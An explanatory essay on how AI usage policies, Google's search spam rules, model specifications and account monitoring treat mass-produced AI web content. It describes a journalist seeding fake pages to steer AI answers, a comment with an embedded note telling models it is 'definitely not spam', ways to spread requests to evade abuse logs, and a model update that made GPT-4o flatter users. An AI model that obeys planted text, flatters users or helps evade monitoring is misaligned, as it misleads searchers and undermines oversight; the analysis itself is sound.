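In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to act if it "discovered" a violation, and in 2024 and 2025 if it "learned" of one. Under the November 2026 policy, it can act if it suspects that a customer may have broken the policy. It can warn the customer, or slow down, limit, suspend or close the account. The 2023 policy had already included warnings and the 2024 version left them out, though Rijo counted the warning as a new, milder option.

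Suspicion is a sensible standard for fake networks, whose operators work hard to hide who they are. It is harder on customers whose case depends on an undefined word. The owner of the egg site can be suspected of spam because of 4,000 similar requests, and he has no definition to cite in his defense. Mistakes could also affect many people, since Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, before it adopted the looser standard.

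The agency's risk depends on how it has arranged its accounts. If all 50 clients share one account and one client turns out to be running a fake review site, Anthropic may suspend the account and leave the other 49 without their copy. Separate accounts would limit the suspension to that client, but 50 linked accounts sending similar requests would also resemble a spammer's attempt to avoid detection.

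## Google's rules for its AI models and for its search engine

If the agency wrote the plumber's 500 pages with Gemini and Google Search then listed them, two separate sets of Google rules would apply. The rules for Google's models cover anyone who uses those models, while the rules for search extend to every page in the results, including pages written with Claude or by hand.

### Spam as a security problem

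Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies to the generative AI in any Google product that refers to the policy. Like OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, it forbids spam without defining it. It forbids content that facilitates "Spam, phishing, or malware" in a section on compromising the security of Google's or other people's services, whereas OpenAI lists spam with deceit and Anthropic lists it with fraud. Google covers frauds and scams in a separate section on misleading activities.

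Treating spam as a security matter makes sense for a program that floods forums with comments, since the program burdens other people's servers and has to get past their filters. It makes less sense for the town pages, which would sit on the plumber's own site and threaten nobody's security. Google defines spam at length in its rules for search, but its rules for Gemini don't refer to that definition, so an agency that uses Gemini to write pages that break the search rules can't be sure whether it has also broken the rules for Gemini.

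The policy also forbids people to deceive others by claiming that AI-generated content is "solely" the work of a human. This is much narrower than a duty to label AI text. An unsigned article about boilers contains no claim about its author, and the word "solely" allows a plumber to draft an article with Gemini, correct it and sign it. A site that credits its articles to an invented heating engineer would probably break the rule even without the words "written by a human", because readers will assume from the byline that a person wrote them.

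Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. An email provider that generates 50,000 spam messages to test its own filter would have a good case for an exception. Google added the language on exceptions in December 2024. Its post *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes the rest of that revision as simpler wording and better categories, with no new rules and no change in enforcement. Google has not changed the policy since, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both revised theirs in November 2026.

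A help page with almost the same title, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, explains how Google enforces the policy. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse. The page's examples of misuse include scams and attempts to get around safety protections but not spam, though the list is only illustrative. When Google confirms a violation, it notifies the user in the product, by email, or both. After repeated violations, it may restrict the user's access to its AI products, their Google account, or both. The restriction notice includes a link to appeal.

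A restricted Google account could harm a marketing agency much more than losing access to a model. The agency can switch to a competitor's model in an afternoon, but it may keep its email, files and clients' advertising in that account.

### Scaled content abuse

Google's search rules are far more specific. Its entry on scaled content abuse covers generating many pages for the "primary purpose" of manipulating search rankings rather than helping users. Google doesn't specify how many pages count as "many". It adds that the practice typically produces large amounts of unoriginal content with little or no value, "no matter how it's created".

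The entry lists five examples:

- using generative AI or similar tools to make many pages without adding value for users
- scraping feeds, search results or other content and turning it into many pages of little value, for instance by translating it or swapping in synonyms
- stitching together content from different web pages without adding value
- creating several sites in order to hide the scale of the operation
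- creating many pages that make little or no sense to a reader but contain search keywords

Only the first example mentions generative AI, and it doesn't apply to all AI text. For instance, a retailer that uses a model to turn its own measurements into 10,000 clear product descriptions has added something for users. The third example describes work that freelance writers did for content farms long before language models could do it.

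Google introduced the rule on 5 March 2024, together with rules against two other practices: buying an expired domain to exploit its old reputation, and placing outside content on a well-ranked site. The new rule replaced an older one on "automatically-generated content", which already treated automation as spam if its main purpose was to manipulate rankings. Google (2024) explained that it isn't always clear whether low-quality content comes purely from automation. A content farm that paid someone to change a few sentences per article could argue that its pages were not automatically generated. The new rule covers content made by machines, people or both, so Google no longer has to establish who or what wrote a page.

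Another difference is that a usage policy against generating spam prohibits making the pages at all, while Google's search rule prohibits only their appearance in search results. Google tells anyone who hosts such content to exclude it from Search, which a site owner can do with a short instruction in the page's code. The plumber could then keep all 500 pages online and link to them from his advertisements.

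### The South Dakota hot dog contest

AI answers give people another reason to publish misleading pages. Google Search shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many results and offers a fuller conversational version called AI Mode. Both draw on web pages, so someone who can influence those pages may be able to influence the answers.

BBC reporter Thomas Germain described in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* how he got AI tools to rank him as a champion hot dog eater. Lily Ray, a specialist in search optimisation, had told him that companies were manipulating AI answers just by publishing articles on their own websites. He wrote a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which reported the results of a fictional contest in South Dakota. He ranked himself first, followed by some real reporters who had given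 permission and some he had made up. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking.

Germain also wrote a page about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for the subject during the recording, Google's AI Overview described a Portland officer Germain had made up, Sergeant Danny Chen, who used hoops to direct traffic.

These were easy targets. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* pointed out that hardly anyone searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so Germain's page had no competition. Another reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, then published an article that ranked herself first, but it did not displace him. Germain attributed this to a BBC article and several blog posts that had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article also said it was false.

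The plumber's position is similar to Germain's because very few pages discuss the best plumber in a small town, whereas thousands agree on what Plato thought. Germain warned against relying on AI answers for product recommendations and local businesses. He had also found health answers that drew on a company's fake study and personal finance answers that drew on sponsored content. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

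Google changed its spam policies on 15 May 2026. According to Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, the opening sentence used to define spam as techniques to deceive users or "manipulate our Search systems into ranking content highly". The new version refers to featuring content prominently, and gives attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search as an example. Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* mentioned Germain's stunt as background, but eWeek reports that Google says it was already enforcing these rules and has only clarified them.

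The new sentence fits Germain's page better than the entry on scaled content abuse, since he needed only one page. It also applies whether or not the authorship is hidden. Anthropic's clause on seeding sources requires hidden authorship, so his signed article would not have broken it. However, the new sentence covers only Google Search, so it doesn't protect people who ask ChatGPT.

The entry on scaled content abuse still refers only to search rankings. Someone who publishes 10,000 pages for an AI system to quote, without caring where they rank, falls outside its literal wording. PPC Land (2026) interprets the entry as covering such publishers anyway, which is probably right given the new opening sentence.

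Enforcement may be harder for AI answers than for ordinary results, because pushing a page off the first page of results won't necessarily keep it out of the answer above them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results. The cited domains were more credible on average than those on the first page, so this doesn't suggest that the answers are full of spam.

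Google also has to recognise mentions that somebody has bought or invented. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google compares them to paid links, which its systems detect and ignore. A paid link leaves a technical trace, but a blog sentence that calls a plumber "the firm we always ring" looks the same whether or not the blogger means it. PPC Land noted that Google took years to get good at detecting paid links and that its signals for invented mentions are less established.

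### How much of the web AI has written

Nobody has measured how much scaled content abuse the web contains, because that would require judging the purpose of millions of pages. Researchers have instead measured how much text is AI-written, using software that searches for statistical patterns typical of language models.

The largest and most careful study is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 5.1 million pages, dating from January 2019 to August 2026, from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They ran the detector Open Pangram on every page and a second detector, Binoculars, on the English pages. They used pages from before 2022, when AI text was very rare, to measure how often the detectors flagged human writing by mistake, and texts of known origin to measure how often they missed AI writing. After correcting for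 both errors, they estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI wrote or edited, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

A Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% for pages entirely in English a month later. The threefold gap is surprising because both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram.

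Some of the gap probably comes from AI text that the detector missed, which Pew did not correct for. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, where detectors do worst, and this removed about two-fifths of the archive. False positives explain little of the gap, because Open Pangram flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Pew also ran part of its sample through Pangram's commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of pages. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two detectors that each flagged 5% of pages at random would still agree on about 90% of them.

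Both figures include pages too old to have been written with AI. The methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives a figure of 35% for pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry such a date, and they may not be typical.

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports a still higher share of AI writing among new articles, about half. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles published between January 2020 and March 2026. Each wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the articles from before ChatGPT, and missed on average fewer than 2% of the test articles that Graphite had generated with recent models. The share has stayed near 50% since early 2025. This is compatible with the accelerating growth that Visokay and colleagues found, because they counted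 all kinds of pages, old and new, while Graphite counted only new articles.

All these numbers depend on detectors keeping up with the models. In *DeGenTWeb* (2026), He and Govindan built a system that uses the Binoculars detector to identify sites whose text is mostly machine-written. It worked well in 2025 on sites they had made with the website builder Wix. In September 2026, after Wix had overhauled its builder, they made 67 more, and the system recognised none of them. It also missed all the test sites they wrote with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector caught all the new Wix sites, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. In Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), researchers said that a definitive count was impossible with the tools of the time, and newer models have since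 made counting harder.

A high share of AI text also doesn't mean an equally high share of spam. Visokay and colleagues found the most AI text on sites that few others link to, including those of a French roofing contractor and a Louisville dog-walking service. In a study by He and Govindan, many of the mostly machine-written sites belonged to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers, and contained a description of the firm and an appointment form. Most of the businesses probably used AI only to avoid writing the pages themselves.

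### What people see when they search

Searchers never see most of the web, so the share of AI text in search results matters more to them than the share across the whole web. Graphite examined AI text in search results in *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, and He and Govindan did so for Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Law (2026) gives more recent figures for Google in *Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*, a study by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) examines the sources that chatbots cite.

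| Study | Sample | Detector and known errors | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | Articles in the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 keywords, June 2025 | Surfer: flags 4.2% of human articles, misses 0.6% of AI articles | 14% overall, 7% in first place |
| He and Govindan | 18,169 sites from Bing results for 10,000 how-to searches, February to August 2025 | Binoculars on 15 pages per site: flags 0.12% of human sites, misses about 2% of AI sites from older models | 13.6% of sites |
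| Law | About 150,000 pages from Google's top ten, June 2026 | Ahrefs' own detector: no published error rate | 8.4% in first place, 11.7% in tenth (pages with at least 80% AI text) |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited for 712 questions on politics, health and the environment | Pangram: in Graphite's tests, flagged 1.8% of human articles and missed 1.4% of AI articles | About 16% of sources |

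The first row probably overstates the share, because a detector that wrongly flags 4.2% of human articles produces many false alarms when most articles are human. If its error rates were the same for search results as in Graphite's tests, a simple correction would give:

- all positions: (14% − 4.2%) ÷ (100% − 4.2% − 0.6%) ≈ 10%
- first place: (7% − 4.2%) ÷ (100% − 4.2% − 0.6%) ≈ 3%

Whichever figure is used, AI text makes up a much smaller share of Google's results than the half that Graphite found among new articles. This gap has simpler explanations than Google's spam enforcement. Search results include many articles from before ChatGPT, which have had years to collect links and readers. AI text is also most common on sites that few others link to, which would tend to rank low even if Google had no rule on scaled content.

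Law's data also look more like the result of ordinary ranking than of a ban. The share of heavily AI-written pages rose gradually from first place to tenth, and every position had some. Pages with a lot of AI text appeared in search results a third to a half as often as the others. Law concluded that Google demotes poor content, including much AI text, but doesn't penalise text for being AI-written. His employer sells tools for producing content, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the conclusion also matches what Google says.

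The clearest signs of enforcement come from individual sites. Search specialists, including Lily Ray, have collected traffic graphs of sites that published AI text in bulk, rose quickly in Google's results and collapsed a few months later, a pattern they call "Mount AI". Law found no such collapse in the averages for his AI-heavy pages. This is consistent with Google acting against only a minority of sites for publishing in bulk, though the averages can't prove it.

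On Bing, He and Govindan found that sites with mostly machine-written text were at even less of a disadvantage. These sites had a median position of 12, compared with 11 for other sites, and 43.8% of searches returned at least one mostly machine-written site in the top ten. The results may be weak evidence about Google, and they don't prove that Bing failed to remove spam, since some of the machine-written sites may have given good advice.

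### Telling purpose from a page

The rule on scaled content abuse depends on why somebody made the pages, which is usually hard to tell from the pages themselves. Wanting to rank well isn't evidence of abuse, because almost everyone who publishes on the web wants people to find their work. Many site owners also want to help their readers, and even the owner of a site with 4,000 articles on boiling eggs may sincerely believe the articles are useful. An outsider can't tell which of the two aims is the "primary" one.

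AI detectors can't settle the question either. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Results Still Rank Heavily AI-Flagged Pages*, which discusses Law's study, a high score is a reason to look at a page but doesn't prove that the page is weak.

In effect, Google infers the purpose from the resulting content. Most of its five examples describe things that a reviewer can check, such as copied text, stitched-together passages and sentences that make no sense. In its guidance on AI content, Google also refers site owners to the guidelines for its quality raters, who grade search results. Those guidelines have sections on scaled content abuse and on content with little or no effort, originality or added value.

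This works quite well for the plumber, whose 500 pages are nearly identical without the town names. The chain's pages would still give each branch's own details, so Google can tell the two cases apart without knowing what either owner wanted.

Google can also look beyond a single site. He and Govindan found 18 mostly machine-written sites that shared one account with AdSense, Google's advertising programme, and therefore earned money for one owner. Each site covered a single narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. Together they had more than 290,000 posts. At late-2026 prices, GPT-6 Luna would write that many 800-word articles for about $155. A reader of one article could not know any of this, but the number of sites, the invented authors and the common owner make the purpose fairly clear. Google has the AdSense data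 that connects the sites, though He and Govindan did not investigate whether its search team uses it.

The egg site has none of these signs. Its articles add little to what other pages already explain, but the same is true of many honest recipe blogs. If Google treats low value as evidence of a bad purpose, it will sometimes punish sincere but dull writers who haven't broken the rule as Google wrote it. It will also miss people who publish useful pages only to rank well, though that mistake matters less because readers still benefit.

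Google explains its rule on outside content that exploits a well-ranked site in more detail than its rule on scaled content abuse. The European Commission began investigating the rule on outside content in November 2025. Google lists "objective factors" that reviewers may consider under that rule, including whether the design matches the rest of the site, whether anyone takes responsibility for the text, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. It says that no single factor is necessary or sufficient, and works through three examples. In one, Google would probably act against an unsigned article on a business publication's site that links to a marketplace for CBD oil and copies text from elsewhere. The entry on scaled content abuse has no list of factors or worked examples, although several of the same factors would suit it.

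If Google penalizes a site after a human review, it tells the owner through Search Console, its service for site owners. An owner who thinks this penalty, called a "manual action", is a mistake can ask Google to reconsider it. If an automated system lowers the site's ranking instead, the owner may notice only a drop in visitors.

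## What OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution tell the model to do

Developers write usage policies for customers, who know why they want 500 pages, and model specifications mainly for the model, which often has only the text of one conversation to judge from. A customer can therefore break the usage policy by making 500 requests, even if the model was right to fulfil each one.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The model should list some, even though a thief could ask the same question. If a thief uses the answer, OpenAI considers that "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and may act against the account under its usage policies.

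The model has even less information when a request comes through the API. The developer's software selects which messages to include, and the model can't determine whether anyone other than the developer will read the answer.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and gave context more attention. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and material from tools. In ChatGPT, a model with access to past chats could therefore detect that a user who wants a page about one town asked for nearly the same page about another town yesterday. But according to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), the new guidance is meant to help the model understand what people intend and prefer, so a model that follows it would probably reuse yesterday's template.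 Memory also makes no difference if an agency's program requests each town's page separately, with no history.

### OpenAI's reasons for refusing

Under the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, the model should never refuse a request unless the "chain of command" requires it. This chain ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, then the application developer's, then the user's. Guidelines that the context can override come last.

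OpenAI meant the Model Spec's "Stay in bounds" section to cover every reason for its models to refuse, according to the company's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 edition. In the October 2025 edition, the only content that the model may never produce is sexual content involving minors. A second category, restricted content, includes detailed instructions for dangerous activities, targeted political manipulation, other people's copyrighted work and private information. Neither category includes spam.

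OpenAI's Model Spec does use the word "spam" in an example where the model filters comments. A comment under a post about a new business advertises a cryptocurrency called PUGCOIN and includes a note telling language models that it is "definitely not spam". The model should classify it as spam anyway. OpenAI uses the example to teach models to ignore instructions hidden in quoted text, but it also shows that the company expects a model to recognise spam, at least when it is this obvious.

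The model should also operate within applicable law, which could matter for the roofer who wants to email 2,000 homeowners. The United States allows unsolicited commercial email if the sender follows rules such as offering a way to opt out, whereas EU countries generally require consent before a business emails private individuals. A model could therefore have a reason to refuse a roofer in Munich but not a roofer in Ohio. It would first need information on where the homeowners live and whether they have agreed to receive the roofer's emails.

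### The commitment on "targeted or scaled" manipulation

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec opens with a few "red-line principles". In one, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes. This promise is still in force. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this edition with the updated one and found the red lines unchanged.

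The promise probably does little to stop a model from writing mass-produced web pages, though its wording might seem to cover them. OpenAI placed it in the overview, which is mainly for human readers and comes before the direct instructions to the model. It is also part of a principle about keeping humanity in control of AI and appears next to civic participation, which suggests that it concerns propaganda more than a plumber's advertising. The twelve fake websites that all recommend the plumber come closer to manipulation than his 500 town pages do.

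The corresponding instruction to the model covers only targeted political manipulation. For example, the model must not write a letter designed to persuade 32-year-old Black men to take a particular position on abortion, but it may write a persuasive speech for a general audience. OpenAI adds that its usage policies separately prohibit generating political messages at scale. This division is sensible because a single request usually shows whom a message is aimed at, but rarely how many similar messages the customer has requested.

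Some passages do concern people outside the conversation. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec tells the model to consider the plausible preferences of third parties when it interprets an instruction, and to favour actions that disrupt non-users as little as possible. The second requirement belongs to a rule on side effects, such as sending emails or deleting files, so it hardly applies to a model that only writes. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has since demoted this rule from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. He regretted the change, though it may make little difference in practice.

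Two of the 2026 edition's five core values could apply to the plumber's pages. According to Newsroom America's summary, minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the people affected and following social and professional norms. Wasted visits are a foreseeable consequence of 500 near-identical pages, and many search specialists would call such pages bad practice. A model could use these values to justify asking the agency a question or suggesting better pages. They are a weaker basis for refusing, because most of the rules remain defaults that developers and users can change, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Its account of the new sections mentions context, people's own choices and social norms, but not spam.

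### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published the current form of Claude's constitution in January 2026. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue. The constitution also has a short list of absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, which cover acts such as helping to build biological weapons. Spam is not on the list, so Claude has to use judgment when asked to produce it.

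Anthropic asks Claude to care about people outside the conversation as well as its customers. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. When a request could cause harm, Claude should consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they consented, and how much Claude's help adds to what is already freely available.

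Some of these factors weigh against writing the plumber's pages, which would probably waste many visitors' time without their consent. But each visitor would lose only a few seconds, and a rival model could write the pages just as well.

Anthropic also wants Claude to help people reason well and to play a good part in an "epistemic ecosystem" increasingly influenced by AI. Most of the constitution's discussion of this concerns manipulation and unhealthy dependence on AI, so it gives Claude little guidance on dull, mass-produced articles.

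### Everyone who might send the same request

Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would work best across all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse its help, while others are harmless enough that it should help even if most senders have bad intentions.

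Suppose the agency's program asks for 300 words about a plumber who serves one named town. If a thousand people sent that message, perhaps 900 would be real local plumbers or work for one. Refusing would fail those 900 and only slightly inconvenience the other 100. Claude should write the page, and probably still should if only 100 of the thousand were genuine, because one misleading page about burst pipes does little damage.

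The answer changes if the agency pastes all 500 towns into one message and mentions that the plumber has a single workshop. Few one-man firms serve 500 towns, so most people who send this message probably want doorway pages. But a plumber might cover a large rural area with hundreds of villages, or the agency might want a list of places for one page and have explained that badly. Refusing would be unfair to these people. Claude could instead ask whether the plumber travels to every town and how the towns differ, which they could answer in perhaps a minute. It could also write the pages without implying that he has a workshop in each town.

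Asking a question only works if somebody is there to answer. If the agency's program automatically saves every response as a web page, Claude's question about travel distances will appear on the plumber's website as the page for Springfield.

Anthropic intends this kind of reasoning to help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. It helps most when an individual piece is still suspicious, such as one step of a recipe for a poison. It helps less when a spammer requests web pages one town at a time, because a single request isn't suspicious when honest plumbers regularly ask for the same thing.

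OpenAI uses similar reasoning in parts of its Model Spec. In one example from the October 2025 edition, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. OpenAI wants the model to give him general arguments without tailoring them to him, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. OpenAI also applies this reasoning to refusals, warning the model against avoiding topics in a way that could shut some viewpoints out of public life "if repeated at scale".

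For ambiguous requests, however, OpenAI tells the model to assume good intentions and avoid unnecessary questions, so the model would probably write all 500 pages, perhaps with a note about its assumptions.

### The argument from dispersed costs

None of the plumber's pages harms any one person enough to justify a refusal, but their combined harm to all their readers may be considerable. OpenAI raised a similar concern about automated copywriting in 2022.

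Suppose that each of the 500 pages attracts 200 visitors who are of no use to the plumber, and that each visitor loses 15 seconds before going back to the search results:

- 500 pages × 200 wasted visits = 100,000 wasted visits
- 100,000 visits × 15 seconds = 1,500,000 seconds
- 1,500,000 seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 417 hours

The argument that the model should decline then has five premises:

1. A wasted visit is a real cost, even if it is too small for anyone to complain about.
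2. Small costs to many people add up, so 100,000 losses of 15 seconds are about as bad as 417 lost hours.
3. The pages cause the loss, because without them the visitors would have found something more useful.
4. The loss is greater than the benefit to the client and to any visitors whom the pages help.
5. A model should give weight to costs that fall on people outside the conversation.

The first premise is hard to deny. The second is more controversial in general, since many philosophers doubt that any number of trivial annoyances could outweigh, say, one person's death. But this case compares strangers' time with a plumber's income, and people trade time for money constantly.

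Whether the third premise holds depends on what the pages displace. If they push a real local plumber's page down the search results, visitors lose time because of them, but if they displace another agency's doorway pages, visitors would have wasted the 15 seconds anyway.

The fourth premise is the most sensitive to the numbers. If a visitor's time is worth $20 an hour, the 417 hours are worth about $8,300. If the plumber makes $150 profit on each job, the pages would need to bring him 56 jobs before his gain exceeded the visitors' loss. That is one job for every nine pages, which is quite possible over a few years.

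His gain overstates the overall benefit. Most of those customers had a leaking pipe and would have hired somebody anyway, so much of his profit comes at the expense of other plumbers. If equally good rivals would otherwise have done 50 of the 56 jobs, the pages created only six jobs' worth of new profit, or $900. On these assumptions the pages do more harm than good, but the assumptions are invented. With 20 wasted visits per page, the loss would be about $830, and the pages would do slightly more good than harm.

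OpenAI mostly rejects the fifth premise as a ground for refusal. The October 2025 Model Spec forbids the model to pursue its own goals or act as an enforcer of morality. The model may consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when it interprets the rules, but it should never act directly on that aim unless someone instructs it to. This caution is justified because a model that refused work whenever it estimated that the social costs were too high would apply that estimate to millions of customers, and the example shows how easily the result can change sign.

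Anthropic accepts the fifth premise more readily, but it also warns Claude against citing unlikely harms and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. Claude should therefore treat the argument as one consideration, and whether it justifies a refusal depends on the first four premises.

### "He will just use another model"

One objection is that refusing achieves nothing, because the agency will get its pages from another model. This objection is stronger for spam than for most other kinds of misuse. The plumber's 500 pages would cost about 10 cents to write, and many models can write them, including open-weight models that the agency could run on its own computer. The harm to visitors would be the same whichever model wrote the pages.

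The usual reply is that every developer could make the same argument, and if all of them did, no model would refuse anything. Also, every copy of a model has the same parameters and tends to respond the same way, so a model that declines such requests declines them for all its customers, some of whom will give up or rethink their plans. Those who give up will mostly be the careless ones, though, because people who make doorway pages for a living will know which models will write them.

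A better reply is that the model has options other than refusing. It could ask the agency for details specific to each area, such as travel times, call-out fees or jobs the plumber has done there, and write fewer but more informative pages. If the agency accepts, visitors are better off than if it had gone to a more compliant model. If the agency still wants the original 500 pages and goes elsewhere, the result is the same as if the model had refused.

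### "The model can't know the purpose"

The other objection is that the model shouldn't act on a suspicion when it lacks information about what the pages are for. The same list of 500 towns could come from a chain with a branch in each one.

But the model doesn't need to be certain before it asks a question or leaves out a false claim. If the agency has mentioned that there is only one workshop, the model already knows enough not to write "your local workshop in Springfield" 500 times, and it can object to that sentence without guessing at the agency's motives. The more a response would burden an honest customer, the more evidence the model should have first, so it needs very little to ask a question and much more to refuse.

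This reply fails when the agency sends a separate request for each town and doesn't mention the workshop, because the model then has no evidence to weigh and can't recognise anything as false.

### Testing whether models follow the rules

A specification describes how a developer wants its model to behave, and the model may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Constantin found the same caveat repeated with the 2026 edition. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, although the Model Spec discouraged flattery.

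OpenAI tested how often its models complied with the Spec as a whole and published the results on its alignment research blog. The later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. In earlier generations, models that reason before answering complied noticeably more often than those that don't. OpenAI cautions that comparing older and newer models favors the newer ones, because the Spec changed after it trained the older ones.

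These scores are weak evidence of whether a model will write spam. The Spec doesn't list spam as prohibited or restricted content, so a model could write all 500 town pages without losing a point for generating forbidden material. Better examples in the Spec would help. Mowshowitz criticised many of those that OpenAI added in 2026 because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once, so the model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases.

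A test of how often models refuse to write spam would also need carefully chosen requests. If the researchers asked for "10,000 spam emails", a model could pass by reacting to the word "spam", which real spammers have no reason to use. If they asked for one page about a plumber in one town, a refusal would be a mistake. It would be more informative to ask for 500 pages for a chain, with each branch's address and opening hours, and 500 pages for a man with one workshop. A good model would write the first set promptly and raise some objection to the second. A test that counted only refusals would give a perfect score to a model that refused both, even though the chain's request was legitimate.

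## How account monitoring works, and the search spam network found in 2024

When the agency's program requests one town page at a time, no single request contains evidence of a larger scheme, but the developer's servers receive all 500 requests from the same account. The developer can compare the requests, link the account to others and check who is paying. How much it learns depends on what it records, how long it keeps the records and whether it can tell a spammer from a legitimate bulk user such as a weather service.

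### What a developer records

By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of how customers use its API. The logs may contain customers' prompts, the model's answers and the scores that automatic classifiers gave them. OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

Thirty days of logs is enough to capture an order that takes one minute. An agency could get around the limit by asking for 20 pages a month, so that the logs never held more than a few dozen. But the full set would take two years, longer than most plumbers would wait for their advertising.

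OpenAI also collects "system data", which excludes the customer's text but includes account information, billing details, usage statistics and the "structured output schema". This schema is a form that a customer can give the model to fill in, with fields such as headline and body. A field called "town" in the agency's form would suggest a template even to someone who never reads a page, but the weather service's form would have the same field.

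The speed and timing of requests are better evidence of automation on a chat website than on the API. Nobody types a request every two seconds all night, so a program is probably running any ChatGPT or Claude.ai account that does this. The same pattern is normal on the API, where every customer uses a program to send requests.

Batch processing makes the pattern easier to find. To get the half-price rate, the agency has to submit its requests together, and OpenAI stores the batch until the customer deletes it. OpenAI does this even for customers whose text it has otherwise agreed not to keep.

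Sign-up and payment details can link accounts even when their texts have nothing in common, as when ten accounts pay with one card. These details alone can also get an account closed. In Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), users report that Anthropic blocked them after they proved their identity with Russian documents. Anthropic lists opening an account from an unsupported location among its reasons for bans, so these bans may have had nothing to do with what the users wrote.

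### Moderation tools have no category for spam

Developers also run classifiers, programs that score a text for a particular kind of content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that are Claude models the company has instructed or specially trained for the task. Several can run during one conversation, each checking for a different type of harm.

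OpenAI offers programmers a free moderation tool for checking the text in their own applications. Its 13 categories cover harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but not spam. The equivalent tools from Google and Microsoft had no spam category in 2025 either. The adjustable filters in Google's Gemini API covered content such as harassment, hate speech and dangerous instructions, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety covered hate, sex, violence and self-harm.

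The omission makes sense for tools that score one text at a time. A page about burst pipes would score close to zero in all 13 of OpenAI's categories, and so would its 500th version. A classifier could recognise some spam, such as an advertisement for a miracle pill, from a single text, but it would miss nearly everything a content farm publishes.

OpenAI's free tool has no spam category, so a copywriting website can't rely on it to find spammers among its own users. OpenAI may still use other classifiers internally to score text for spam.

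### Identifying somebody else's user

If the plumber's agency orders its pages from such a website, its requests reach OpenAI mixed with those of the website's other users. An identifier for each user can separate them, though OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends sending one but doesn't require it. The website makes the identifier by hashing the user's name or email address into a string of characters. The same name or address always produces the same string, so OpenAI can tell, without learning who the user is, that one user out of 3,000 sent all 500 requests.

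With an identifier, OpenAI can block that one user without blocking the website's other customers. OpenAI says it currently has no way to lift a block, and it expects the website to stop the blocked person from registering again.

Websites that don't send user identifiers risk losing access for all their users. In cases of suspected cyberattacks, OpenAI states that it may temporarily cut off an entire organisation if it doesn't send them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, warns customers that requests without an identifier share a single identity, so a block triggered by one user can affect the whole account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how a similar service passes identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

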